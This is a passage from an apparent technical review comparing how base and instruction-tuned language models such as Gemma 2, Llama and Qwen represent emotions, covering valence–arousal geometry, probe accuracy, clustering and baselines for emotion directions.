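| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tuned | 171 | .81 | .66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | Base | 171 | .72 | .67 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned | 27 | .89 | .54 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B, Apertus-8B | Tuned | 171 | .83, .76 | .45 at most |

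The figures in the table are not directly comparable. Sun et al. and van der Ben et al. report the result from whichever layer did best, while the other two studies chose a layer by its depth. Sun et al. also used the model's own ratings.

Hollowell found that in base Gemma 2 27B, PC1's correlation with valence was around .5 in the early layers and averaged .74 from layer 27 to layer 34. PC2's correlation with arousal changed sign several times across layers, from −.28 at layer 10 to .47 at layer 17, −.41 at layer 26 and .67 at layer 31, even though Hollowell oriented the component by the same rule at every layer.

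Much of this instability comes from changes in which component captures arousal. At layer 26, PC2 alone had an absolute correlation of .41 with arousal, but PC2 and PC3 together reached .71, so the arousal information was already present, mostly on PC3. At layer 31, PC1 explained twice as much variance as PC2, so a small change in the vectors is unlikely to move valence off PC1. PC2 and PC3 explained much closer shares of the variance, 13.4 and 11.6 percent, so they could easily mix or swap.

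The choice of emotions can cause the same kind of change. To learn why Sun and colleagues found no single arousal component, Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions. Arousal moved off PC2 in two out of three sets, and its median correlation with PC2 fell to .43. When Hollowell instead fitted several components to the arousal ratings, as Sun and colleagues did, the correlation was .89, close to their .87. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about arousal, although one used a base model and the other tuned models.

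Arousal correlations also depend more on the stories than valence correlations do. Changing the stories roughly doubled van der Ben and colleagues' highest arousal correlations but moved the highest valence correlation in each model by only .04. With nine stories per emotion, compared with Hollowell's 1,200, chance differences between the sets could have had a larger effect.

The results also depend on the choice of human ratings. PC2 in base Gemma 2 27B correlated with arousal at .67 using the 1977 ratings, .64 using NRC-VAD and .50 using the noisier ratings of Warriner and colleagues.

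### How much comes from the words alone

Hollowell's test of the static token embeddings suggested that vocabulary alone could produce much of the valence axis in base Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell later repeated the test on all six Gemma 2 models, three base and three tuned. PC1 of the embedding vectors correlated with valence at .48 to .51. The correlation between PC2 and arousal was only .12 to .18 and was not significant in any model.

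Older word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text, show the same pattern. As Hollowell notes, Geoff Hollis and Chris Westbury found in 2016 that valence, but not arousal, appears among the leading principal components of such vectors.

Other parts of the layout are also present before the first layer. In the embeddings of base Gemma 2 27B, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of .96. The embeddings' full table of cosines between emotions had a similarity of .88 to the table at layer 31, about the same as the average for the first twelve layers. The overall arrangement changed most between layers 22 and 26.

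This evidence has two weaknesses. The valence result depends on removing the components found in neutral text. Without that step, the correlation falls from .48 to .38 in base Gemma 2 27B and is close to zero in the 2B and 9B models. The arousal result covers only PC2. Hollowell concludes that the network has to construct the arousal dimension, but arousal was on PC3 in some later layers, so it could also be on a different component in the embeddings.

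There is also good evidence that emotion vectors respond to more than vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from someone who felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, even though the message was still cheerful. In another test, a user said that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described plans for an anniversary party. The later layers still reflected the difference while processing the sentence about the party, which was identical in both versions.

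These tests measure how active a vector is in context, while the embedding test measures how the vectors are arranged, so both results can be true. Word choice could account for much of the valence axis even if the later layers use the same directions to represent what a situation means.

### What the maps can say about tuning

Base Gemma 2 27B has the circumplex, so the structure does not require instruction tuning. Choi and Weber's results for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B support the same conclusion if those are the base versions. The 27B model gives clearer evidence than the 9B model because Google trained it from scratch, but trained the 9B model partly on a larger model's predictions.

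The maps cannot show whether tuning strengthens or weakens the structure. Claude's valence correlation (.81) was higher than base Gemma's (.72), but within the margin of error around Gemma's. Hollowell also noticed a visible gap between the most pleasant emotions and the rest in Claude's published plot, while in base Gemma they blend into the others. Tuning could have produced that gap, but so could any of the other differences between the two models, which come from different developers and learned from different data.

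Two tuned models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, have opposite valence patterns across their layers, and van der Ben and colleagues could not tell whether architecture, training data or tuning was responsible. To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers need to compare a base model with its own tuned version.

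## The Gemma 2 comparison of base and tuned geometry

Hollowell compared the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 models at three sizes, with about 2, 9 and 27 billion weights (2B, 9B and 27B). All six models read the same 205,200 stories as plain text, without a chat template. Hollowell took the emotion vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through each network: layer 17 of 26 in the 2B models, layer 28 of 42 in the 9B models and layer 31 of 46 in the 27B models.

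According to Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the company trained the base models on prompts paired with responses, most of which a larger model had written. It also used reinforcement learning with a reward model, and averaged the weights of several models that it had tuned with different settings. Averaging may cancel out changes that vary from one tuning run to the next, so a model from a single run might differ more from its base.

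### Predictions and thresholds

Hollowell registered the measures, predictions and thresholds on July 20, 2026, before extracting vectors from five of the six models. The results for base 27B were already known from the earlier replication. Hollowell added some details of the tests five days later, after the extraction but before judging any comparison.

The main predictions were that tuning would strengthen PC1's correlation with valence ratings and PC2's correlation with arousal ratings, and would slightly raise both components' shares of the variance. A change counted only if it was at least .15 for a correlation or one percentage point for a share of variance. The one-point minimum came from a discrepancy in Anthropic's paper, where a caption and a figure give variance shares that differ by a point.

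| Model | PC1 and valence | PC2 and arousal | PC1 share | PC2 share | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | .711 | .499 | 31.6% | 12.7% | 6.90 |
| 2B tuned | .764 | .363 | 31.9% | 12.7% | 6.88 |
| 9B base | .715 | .577 | 29.8% | 13.9% | 7.34 |
| 9B tuned | .777 | .554 | 29.2% | 13.6% | 7.61 |
| 27B base | .720 | .668 | 26.7% | 13.4% | 8.39 |
| 27B tuned | .772 | .578 | 27.3% | 12.9% | 8.27 |

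Both correlations were stronger than chance in every model, so all six have a recognizable valence axis and arousal axis. Model size affected the spread of variance more than tuning did. From 2B to 27B, PC1's share fell by nearly five points and the participation ratio rose by about 1.4 in both base and tuned models. Tuning changed PC1's share by at most 0.7 points and the participation ratio by at most 0.27, and both went up at some sizes and down at others. If tuning had reduced the number of dimensions the emotions occupy, the participation ratio should have fallen at every size. Hollowell did not calculate a margin of error for that ratio, so the small changes from tuning may be noise.

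### What stayed the same

Hollowell compared nine pairs of models: the base and tuned versions at each size, and six pairs of different sizes with the same kind of training. In every pair, the two tables of cosines between emotions had a similarity between .9917 and .9964, where 1 means identical. When Hollowell resampled the stories, two tables from the same model had a similarity of .9976 or higher in 95 percent of cases. The base and tuned models differed by more than that, so tuning did change the similarities between emotions, but only slightly.

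Tables can differ and still score high on this scale. In base 27B, the table from the static token embeddings had a similarity of .88 to the one at layer 31, and halving arousal in the four-emotion example still gave a similarity of .98. A score above .99 is therefore good evidence that emotions kept their neighbors and opposites, but it doesn't rule out some loss along a single dimension.

Hollowell had expected a base model to resemble its own tuned version, which inherits its weights, more than it resembled a base model of another size. Instead, the scores for the tuning pairs fell within the range for the size pairs. Models of different sizes do not share weights, so such close agreement evidently does not require inherited weights. Much of it may come from similar training text and from the stories themselves.

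The emotions also formed similar groups across models. Hollowell sorted each model's emotions into ten groups with k-means, a clustering method whose results depend partly on a random starting point. The groups from two different models matched about as well as the groups from two runs on the same model. In every model, an average of seven or eight of an emotion's ten nearest neighbors belonged to its own group.

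Another test used Procrustes alignment to predict each emotion's vector in one model from its vector in another, with the rotation fitted to other emotions. A prediction succeeded if it was closer to the correct emotion's vector than to any of the other 170 in the target model. Across thirty combinations of source and target model, only two of 5,130 predictions failed.

The match extended beyond valence and arousal. In the main test, from base 2B to base 27B, 96.5 percent of predictions still succeeded after Hollowell removed PC1 and PC2 from both sets of vectors. With only those two components, the correct emotion typically ranked 17th.

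These results are much less impressive because a simple word count does about as well. Hollowell built one model's vectors from half of the 100 story topics and the other model's from the remaining half, and found success rates of 87 to 92 percent. Hollowell then ran the same test on a bag of words, which counts the words in each emotion's stories and ignores their order. It matched 88 percent of the emotions without a language model or a fitted rotation, and removing the emotions' own names made no difference.

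A model can therefore do well on this test using only the words Claude chose for each emotion. A tuned model could process emotional situations very differently from its base model and still pass, because both are given the same words. The test does rule out a wholesale rearrangement of the emotions.

Hollowell notes that the stability fits the persona selection model, a proposal by researchers at Anthropic that tuning brings out an assistant character from the many characters a base model can already portray. If so, the base model would already have the emotional concepts the character needs. The Gemma results support this only weakly, because a geometry that depends mostly on vocabulary would also survive tuning.

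### Small shifts in valence and arousal

Tuning raised the valence correlation and lowered the arousal correlation at every size. Hollowell had predicted that the arousal correlation would rise. The table gives each change as tuned minus base, with variance shares in percentage points. The intervals come from a further analysis that Hollowell had not registered.

| Measure | 2B | 9B | 27B | Average | Threshold | 95% interval for the average |
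|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 and valence | +.054 | +.062 | +.052 | +.056 | .15 | +.030 to +.091 |
| PC2 and arousal | −.136 | −.023 | −.089 | −.083 | .15 | −.129 to −.045 |
| PC1 and arousal | +.032 | +.033 | +.058 | +.041 | .15 | +.014 to +.069 |
| PC2 and valence | −.081 | −.036 | −.147 | −.088 | .15 | −.139 to −.035 |
| PC1 share | +0.27 | −0.69 | +0.54 | +0.04 | 1.0 | not calculated |
| PC2 share | −0.09 | −0.36 | −0.53 | −0.32 | 1.0 | not calculated |
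| PC3 share | −0.20 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.15 | 1.0 | not calculated |

Every change was below its threshold, so by the registered rules Hollowell found no effect of tuning on any of these measures. The .15 threshold for correlations was much too strict, though, because of how Hollowell derived it. The calculation starts by converting a correlation *r* to Fisher's scale,

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

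On this scale, a correlation based on *n* emotions has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). The difference between two correlations from separate samples of 45 emotions has a standard error of √(1/42 + 1/42), or .22. Near a correlation of .6, this corresponds to a difference of about .14 in *r*, which Hollowell rounded up to .15.

However, the base and tuned models' correlations use the same 45 emotions, so much of their error cancels out in the difference between them. Hollowell estimates that the threshold was six to fifteen times stricter than one that accounts for this overlap.

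The unregistered analysis, which resampled the 45 emotions 2,000 times, did take it into account. Its intervals for all four changes in correlation exclude zero. The drop in PC2's share was also far larger than the random choice of stories could explain (*p* = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰). Tuning therefore changed the geometry slightly, in a consistent direction.

The rise in valence is the more secure of the two main results. The average rise stayed between .052 and .062 when Hollowell switched to the NRC-VAD lexicon or to the ratings by Warriner and colleagues. The average fall in arousal shrank to .042 with the 161 emotions in NRC-VAD and to .052 with the 126 that Warriner and colleagues rated. In the 9B model, arousal fell by .023, which was less than twice the noise from the choice of stories.

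The size of the arousal result also depends on the layer. Two-thirds of the 2B models' 26 layers is 17.33, so Hollowell registered layer 18 as a check. Hollowell's figures for that layer imply that the arousal correlation falls from .656 in the base model to .459 in the tuned one, a drop of about .20 that exceeds even the strict threshold.

### Did arousal shrink or move?

Tuning may weaken PC2's correlation with arousal without removing information about arousal from the model. Hollowell also predicted the arousal ratings from the best weighted combination of PC2 and PC3. Across the six models, this combination's correlation with arousal ranged only from .725 to .750, while that of PC2 alone ranged from .363 to .668. In the 2B pair, PC2's correlation fell by .136 after tuning, but the combined correlation did not fall. In the 27B pair, the combined correlation fell by at most about .02.

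This pattern suggests that some of the arousal information moved from PC2 to PC3. Such a move is plausible in the 27B pair because tuning narrowed the gap between the two components' shares of the variance from 1.8 points to about 1.0, with PC2 still ahead, so they could mix more easily. PC2 also became more negatively correlated with valence at every size, so its high-arousal end shifted toward unpleasant emotions, which is another sign that PC2 changed direction relative to the emotions.

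The combined correlation shows that the tuned models still order emotions by arousal about as well as the base models do. It can't show whether the gap between excited and calm emotions narrowed, because correlations don't depend on scale. The variance shares are more useful for judging that. If the average drop in PC2's share came entirely from emotions moving closer together along that component, their spread would have shrunk by only about 1.4 percent relative to the other dimensions. PC2 and PC3 together lost less than 0.2 points of variance share. Halving the arousal range would have caused a far larger change, since halving the spread along a component cuts its variance by three-quarters.

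Hollowell did not report whether the vectors became shorter or longer overall, so they could have shrunk uniformly without anyone noticing. In base 27B, Hollowell had found that pleasant emotions tended to have longer vectors, with a correlation of .41 between length and position on PC1. Tuning raised this correlation by an average of .095 across the three sizes, just under the threshold of .10 for this measure.

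Pleasant emotions may therefore have moved slightly further from the average emotion than unpleasant ones did, which could help explain the higher valence correlations. Hollowell did not test whether tuning also creates a gap between the most pleasant emotions and the rest, like the one in Claude's plot.

### Whether the directions turned

In all nine pairs, Hollowell aligned the two models' valence–arousal planes by rotating one of them by no more than 2.2 degrees. Each plane used the model's own PC1 and PC2, so the small angle means the two axes separate emotions in nearly the same way in both models. If PC1 ran from unpleasant to pleasant in a base model but from sad to excited in its tuned version, the angle would be much larger.

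The mismatch remaining after the rotation ranged from .016 to .049 in eight of the nine pairs, including all three tuning pairs, compared with at most .007 in 95 percent of the repeated samples from a single model. The planes can line up so well even though arousal partly moved to PC3 because PC3 lies outside the plane. When PC2 tilts toward PC3, the individual emotions shift on the plot, which can leave a mismatch, but the plot as a whole does not turn.

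As in the four-emotion example, this angle does not reveal a rotation shared by all the emotion vectors. Ruling one out requires the cosine between the base and tuned models' valence directions, or between their vectors for the same emotion. Hollowell reports neither in the paper or its appendices. *Gemma Emotion Vectors* lists only the vectors for base 27B, but the release for the six-model study includes vectors from every layer of every model. Other researchers could use these files to calculate the missing cosines, and the change in overall vector length, without running the models.

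Hollowell multiplied emotion vectors by each model's output matrix, which converts hidden states into scores for the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary, to check whether the vectors favored emotion words. The results also allow a rough, indirect comparison of base and tuned directions. For "guilty", the base and tuned 2B models shared four of their top five tokens: "himself", "him", "nightmares" and "blamed". The two 27B models shared "guilt" and "irée", a French word ending. The 9B models shared two tokens with no obvious connection to guilt, including the programming term "tagHelperRunner".

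The base and tuned "guilty" vectors probably point in partly similar directions, because the same obscure tokens, out of 256,000, would be very unlikely to score highly on two unrelated vectors. However, some unusual tokens may score highly on many different vectors. The lists also cover only one emotion and do not show the angle between the two vectors.

Studies of other concepts do not settle how much tuning changes the geometry of emotions. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, extracted a direction for pain from 25 models, including the same six Gemma models. The direction separated sentences about painful situations from controls, such as sentences about fear, roughly as well in base models as in tuned ones, which suggests that models learn to distinguish pain before tuning. But Tagliabue and colleagues extracted a separate direction from each model, so the base and tuned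 directions could still differ. Du and colleagues compared base and tuned directions directly and found little change for truthfulness but a large change for refusal.

### The emotions that moved most

Small average changes can hide larger ones in a few emotions. Hollowell aligned the valence–arousal planes of each base model and its tuned version, then ranked all 171 emotions by how far they had moved. "Regretful" was in the top five at every model size, "guilty" in the top six and "remorseful" in the top thirteen. The 2B and 27B rankings had a rank correlation of .81, so largely the same emotions moved most at both sizes.

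The top three at 27B were "vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful". They stayed in the top ten in at least 99.9 percent of trials when Hollowell varied the neutral dialogues used to clean the vectors, but they did not lead at the smaller sizes. "Spiteful" reached the top ten in only 17 percent of trials at 2B and 7 percent at 9B.

Guilt and regret involve judging one's own conduct, and developers train assistants in how to respond to mistakes and criticism. Hollowell tested whether such self-conscious moral emotions moved more than others, using a group of eight fixed in advance that also included "ashamed", "embarrassed" and "proud". The test detected no effect (*p* = .81), but only seven of the eight had the ratings it required, so it could have missed even a large effect.

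The ranking of emotions by how far they moved is consistent across model sizes, but its cause is unknown. High-arousal emotions tended to move further, as did emotions whose names ranked high among the tokens their vectors favored in the first layer. But the full statistical model explained only 11 percent of the variation in movement, and a version fitted to the 2B models predicted the 27B ranking poorly.

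The ranking measures only distance, so it does not show whether guilt became calmer or more intense, or more or less unpleasant. It also covers only movement within the valence–arousal plane, which accounts for about 40 to 45 percent of the variance. Hollowell discusses the ranking only for base–tuned pairs. If the same emotions also move most between models of different sizes, their positions may be less stable in general, and tuning would not be the specific cause. All three guilt-related emotions were also among the ten whose readings on neutral dialogues fell most in the 27B pair, which is a separate sign that tuning affects guilt.

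### Changes across the layers

The results so far come from one layer per model. Hollowell also compared the base and tuned cosine tables at every layer, measuring change as one minus the correlation between the two tables. Tuning changed the geometry more in later layers, though the changes were small throughout. At 2B, the average change rose from .0042 in the first third of the network to .0055 in the middle third and .0075 in the last third. At 9B, it rose from .0034 to .0055 and then .0073.

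The geometry took its later form at nearly the same depth in the base and tuned models. Hollowell located the first layer from which the table of cosines stayed close to the one at the main layer. This was layer 7 in both 2B models and layer 23 in both 27B models. At 9B it was layer 9 in the base model and layer 10 in the tuned one.

The 27B pair differed sharply near the output. The average change was .0100 in the first third of the layers, .0142 in the middle third and .0213 in the last third. The final increase came entirely from the last two layers, without which the last third averaged .0043. The change rose from .0056 at layer 43 to .0882 at layer 44 and .1755 at layer 45, the last of the 46 layers, which Hollowell numbered from 0.

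Most of this difference came from a drop in the base model. Between layers 43 and 45, the correlation between PC1 and valence fell by .24 in base 27B but did not fall in tuned 27B. By this measure, the base model's emotion vectors lose much of their alignment with valence just before the output, and tuning appears to prevent that loss.

The same divergence produced the only registered tuning result that exceeded its threshold when the registered model sizes were combined. Hollowell measured how closely the tables from seven layers in the second half of each network agreed with each other. Tuning raised this agreement by an average of .014, above the threshold of .01. Almost all of the rise came from the 27B pair, and it disappeared when Hollowell left out layer 45.

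Hollowell re-extracted the vectors from base 27B twice, with different random seeds, and found the divergence both times. It grew gradually from layer 42 to layer 45, most steeply between layers 43 and 44. It was spread over many dimensions. The dimension that changed most accounted for 13.8 percent of the change, and excluding it did not restore the earlier geometry.

The cause is unknown. Other researchers have found that a network's final layers specialize in producing the next token, which could disturb an arrangement based on meaning. Hidden states in the 27B models also shrink abruptly a few layers before the end, but this happens in both the base and tuned versions, so it cannot alone explain why only the base model loses alignment. Model size may not be the explanation either, since Google also trained the 27B model differently from the smaller ones.

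### How far the results extend

All six models belong to one family, with the same tokenizer and similar training data, so the results may not hold for models from other developers. Jeong found close agreement in five small models from other families, which provides some outside support, though Gemma 3 1B was an exception.

The stories also limit the conclusions. Claude wrote all of them in English, and the bag-of-words result shows how much the stories' vocabulary alone can reveal about an emotion. Hollowell has not tested whether base and tuned models would agree as closely on stories by human authors or another model.

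The comparisons with human ratings are limited more by having only 45 rated emotions than by the number of stories. The intervals that exclude zero show that the shifts hold across those 45 emotions, but James Russell and Albert Mehrabian did not choose them at random from all emotions. Rating more emotions could solve this problem, but adding stories would not.

Hollowell also did not test how adding an emotion vector to a model's hidden states changes its text, a method called steering. The study therefore does not show whether either version of Gemma uses this geometry when it writes, or whether the small shifts after tuning affect its replies.

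## Comparisons by class separation, distortion and probe accuracy

Hollowell studied only the Gemma 2 family and compared the average positions of emotions. Other researchers have compared base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral, and the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models. Most measured separation, meaning how easily a classifier can tell one emotion's hidden states from another's.

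Separation depends on both the distance between the emotions' averages and how widely individual texts scatter around them. In the four-emotion example, the average for excited is (2, 1) and the average for calm is (2, −1). If the arousal values for each emotion were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a classifier that divides the two emotions at zero arousal would misclassify 2.3 percent of the texts.

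If tuning halved the scatter, these errors would almost disappear even though the emotion vectors had not changed. If tuning halved both the scatter and the arousal range, the error rate would stay at 2.3 percent. The error rate is an even weaker measure of compression when the classifier is already near perfect. With a standard deviation of 0.2, halving the arousal range would raise the error rate only from almost zero to 0.6 percent.

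### Probe accuracy

These studies use probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) used probes to test whether models recognize emotion from a situation alone. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes without emotion words, covering eight intense emotions such as grief, rage and ecstasy. One grief vignette describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate and a small urn. Keeman also used 96 neutral vignettes and 80 passages that name the emotion. The models were the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

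In all six models, probes told emotional vignettes from neutral ones with an AUC of at least .999. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random emotional vignette above a random neutral one, so chance is .5. The probe gave 24 equally detailed neutral stories an average probability of only .04 of being emotional, so richer storytelling does not explain the result. The tuned models reached this AUC one or two layers earlier than their base models. Tuning therefore preserves the ability to detect emotion, but these scores are too close to the maximum to reveal a moderate change in geometry.

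Telling the eight emotions apart was harder, and the AUC fell slightly after tuning in every pair, from .954 to .933 in Llama 3.2 1B, from .988 to .981 in Llama 3 8B and from .989 to .987 in Gemma 2 9B. The confidence intervals overlap in each pair, so these drops may be noise. Probes trained on the passages with emotion words also transferred less well to the vignettes after tuning, with the largest drop in the 1B pair (.852 to .809).

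Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, ran a much larger test with about 400,000 Reddit-style comments. Some were real, and the tuned model Qwen3-32B rewrote or invented the rest. It also labeled each comment as neutral or with one of six emotions. They trained probes to predict these labels from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. They gave the base models plain text and tested the tuned models both with and without the chat template.

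| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 69.1% | 70.4% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73.1% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.9% | 75.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.5% | 71.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.5% | 71.5% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 73.7% | 77.2% |

Zhang and Zhong conclude that tuning sharpens emotion representations, but on identical text their results support this only for Qwen. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points in the Qwen pairs and fell by 1.8 to 4.1 points in the Llama pairs. With roughly 21,000 test comments, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.3 points, which could explain the smallest Qwen gain but not the Llama losses.

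With the chat template, every tuned model beat its base model. The template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's reply, so the probe gets the hidden state just before the model responds to the comment. Zhang and Zhong did not give the template to the base models, so the gain may come from the template rather than from tuning. The labels may also favor tuned Qwen models, since a tuned Qwen model produced them.

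The final layer is not ideal for comparing base and tuned models because it is used to predict the next token, and the two may predict quite different tokens. In tuned Llama 3.2 3B with the template, accuracy was slightly higher at the middle layer (77.6 percent) than at the final layer (76.7 percent). Zhang and Zhong did not report earlier layers for the base models, so the Llama losses on plain text might be specific to the final layer.

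### Separating pain from other states

Tagliabue and colleagues tested separation along their pain direction rather than training a probe on many emotions. Half of their 200 sentences described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and the other half were controls, such as threats without harm or the feeling of sunlight on skin. They subtracted the average hidden state for the controls from the average for pain, then checked how well the resulting direction separated the two groups in sentences left out of the calculation. The AUC ranged from .91 to 1.00 across the 11 base and 14 tuned models.

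However, such separation does not require a language model. Vocabulary alone can produce a good score, as it did with Hollowell's bag of words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the procedure with static word vectors. The resulting direction separated pain sentences from everyday statements with an AUC of .82 to .88, but it was much worse at separating them from intense positive experiences (.66 to .71).

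Word vectors could not reproduce one result from Tagliabue and colleagues, who built one pain direction from rigid sentence templates and another from freer writing. The two directions had an average cosine of .61 in the language models, compared with .14 to .30 in the word vectors. The language models evidently represent something that the two sets of sentences share beyond their vocabulary.

Adding the pain direction to hidden states produced a similar progression in base and tuned models, from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness, but "pain" or "hurt" appeared in 9.9 percent of the tuned models' texts and 0.8 percent of the base models'. In a similar experiment, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" in 9 of 10 completions at a medium dose, but no words for physical pain in any of 160 completions. The direction may therefore have more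 to do with self-criticism than with pain in general, a possibility that good separation from a chosen set of controls does not rule out.

### Clusters of emotions

Keeman also measured how tightly hidden states cluster by emotion, using the silhouette score. For one text, let *a* be its average distance to texts showing the same emotion and *b* its average distance to texts showing the nearest other emotion. The text's score is

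*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means the text is deep inside its own cluster, and a score near 0 means the clusters overlap. Keeman averaged the scores over the vignettes and the passages with emotion words, then repeated the calculation with the texts grouped by type instead of by emotion.

| Pair | Layer with the best probe (base, tuned) | Clustering by emotion (base, tuned) | Clustering by type of text (base, tuned) |
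|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12, 11 (of 16) | .042, .040 | .108, .129 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18, 32 (of 32) | .044, .091 | .117, .066 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33, 22 (of 42) | .089, .038 | .072, .133 |

After instruction tuning, emotion clusters became more distinct in Llama 3 8B and less distinct in Gemma 2 9B, and they barely changed in Llama 3.2 1B. Keeman suggests that the effect of tuning may depend on the model family. All the separation scores are close to zero, so the clusters overlap heavily even in the two models where they are most distinct.

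The choice of layer may explain the disagreement better than the model family does. Keeman measured the geometry at the layer where each model's probe performed best. The layers in the table come from the probes for passages with emotion words. If Keeman used the same layers for the clusters, the Llama 3 8B comparison was between a middle layer of the base model and the last layer of the tuned one, and the Gemma comparison was between a late layer of the base model and a middle layer of the tuned one. In both pairs, the sharper clusters were in the deeper layer. The 1B models, with nearly matching layers, showed almost no change. Every model's best AUC was at least .999 on the passages with emotion words, so tiny differences determined which layer was best.

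The two clustering scores also moved in opposite directions in all three pairs, though only barely in the 1B pair. Each emotion's cluster includes both vignettes and passages with emotion words. If tuning made a model less sensitive to the type of text, these two groups would move closer together and the cluster's silhouette would rise, even if the emotions stayed as far apart as before.

Keeman's cosines between vignettes and passages that use emotion words provide some evidence that emotion itself mattered in Llama 3 8B. In the base model, the average cosine was .956 when the vignette and passage showed the same emotion and .945 when they showed different ones, a gap of .011 (the paper also gives this gap as .001). In the tuned model, the averages were .887 and .780.

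After tuning, the cosines' distance from 1 was 2.6 times as large for matching emotions and four times as large for different ones. If tuning had only weakened a component shared by all the hidden states, both distances would have grown by about the same factor. The extra growth for different emotions is therefore specific to emotion, although it could come from the difference in layers.

Keeman calls the geometric results exploratory. Keeman also tested whether vignettes about the same emotion but different topics resembled each other more than vignettes about different emotions did. For grief, the *p* value fell from .188 to .006 after tuning in Llama 3 8B and rose from .004 to .080 in Gemma 2 9B. None of the 48 tests across all models and emotions remained significant after correction for multiple testing. With only twelve vignettes per emotion, each test had at best a 40 percent chance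 of detecting gaps of the size Keeman observed for most emotions.

### Reading emotions and writing them

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, compared vectors extracted while models read emotional text with vectors extracted while they wrote it. Each model read three prepared passages per emotion and wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong took a hidden state from the middle of each story. The score was the average cosine similarity between the vectors for 20 emotions, so a lower score means the emotions are better separated.

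When the models wrote text, instruction tuning lowered the score from .633 to .441 in Llama 3.2 3B and from .531 to .493 in Llama 3.1 8B, but left it at .44 in Mistral 7B. When they read text, the score fell from .668 to .596 in Llama 3.2 3B and from .630 to .606 in Llama 3.1 8B, and stayed at .60 in Mistral 7B.

Jeong concludes that tuning amplifies emotion during writing without substantially changing how a model represents emotion while reading. The Llama results fit this only loosely, because Llama 3.2 3B changed more while reading (.072) than Llama 3.1 8B did while writing (.038). Jeong counts the .038 change as a weak improvement.

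Unlike the reading scores, the writing scores also depend on how well a model follows instructions. Jeong acknowledges that base models often fail to follow an instruction such as "write a sad story". Their stories for different emotions may therefore be similar, which would bring the vectors closer together even if the model represents the emotions distinctly. The .192 improvement in Llama 3.2 3B could come mostly from the tuned model writing better stories.

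The score also measures something different from the arrangement of emotions on the circumplex. Jeong subtracted the average hidden state for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all the emotions. Jeong's vectors therefore keep whatever all emotional text has in common. The vectors all have length 1, so if *n* vectors have an average cosine of *c*, the squared length of their mean is

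(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) / *n*

For the writing scores in Llama 3.2 3B, the component shared by all the emotion vectors accounts for 65 percent of their total squared length in the base model and 47 percent in the tuned one. Subtracting the average over the emotions would remove this component from both models, and the remaining vectors could have the same layout before and after tuning.

Tagliabue and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can greatly change the cosine between two directions. With their mixed controls as the baseline for pain, the pain direction had a cosine of .12 with fear and .21 with negative emotion. When they built all the directions against neutral sentences, the cosines rose to .58 and .77. The models and sentences stayed almost the same, so these increases come from the calculation. They are larger than any change that Jeong attributes to tuning.

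### Agreement between synthetic and human text

Reichman and colleagues asked whether the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 arrange emotions the same way for different kinds of text. They started with synthetic sentences, made by rewriting neutral sentences to express various emotions, and found the main directions along which the hidden states varied. They then ran human-written text in English and five other languages through the same models, including tweets, headlines, plays and children's articles. The figures below are averages for the English datasets.

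| Measure | Llama base | Llama tuned | OLMo base | OLMo tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between synthetic and human averages for an emotion | .84 | .93 | .88 | .90 |
| Error after fitting a linear map between them | 1.81 | 0.93 | 1.90 | 1.03 |
| Stress | .15 | .22 | .59 | .32 |
| Average distance ratio | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.46 | high distortion in 47% of layers |
| Probe accuracy | 47% | 40% | 42% | 47% |

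The cosines, each comparing two kinds of text within the same model, rose with tuning in both families and in the other languages. The increase suggests that emotion directions in tuned models depend less on how the text is written, but it does not show whether they still point the same way as in the base model. The linear map's error also fell by nearly half. Reichman and colleagues did not adjust this error for the size of the hidden states, so it would also fall if tuning made the hidden states smaller.

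Stress compares the distances among human-written texts with those among synthetic sentences showing the same emotions. It is the sum of the squared differences between matching distances, divided by the sum of the squared distances, so identical layouts score 0. Tuning raised stress in Llama and lowered it in OLMo. The paper's discussion is inconsistent about OLMo, with the tuned model's stress given as higher in one passage and lower in another, but the results for individual datasets support a decrease.

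The distance ratio divides each distance in human text by the matching distance in synthetic text, so 1 is ideal. Llama's average ratio fell from 0.97 before instruction tuning to 0.78 after, but the two averages cover different datasets because Reichman and colleagues leave out those with extreme distortion. This removes one of the four English datasets for the base model and two for the tuned one. Of the two datasets left for the tuned model, only news headlines show compression, with the ratio falling from 0.97 to 0.52. The ratio for the other, tweets from a single collection, rose from 0.90 to 1.04.

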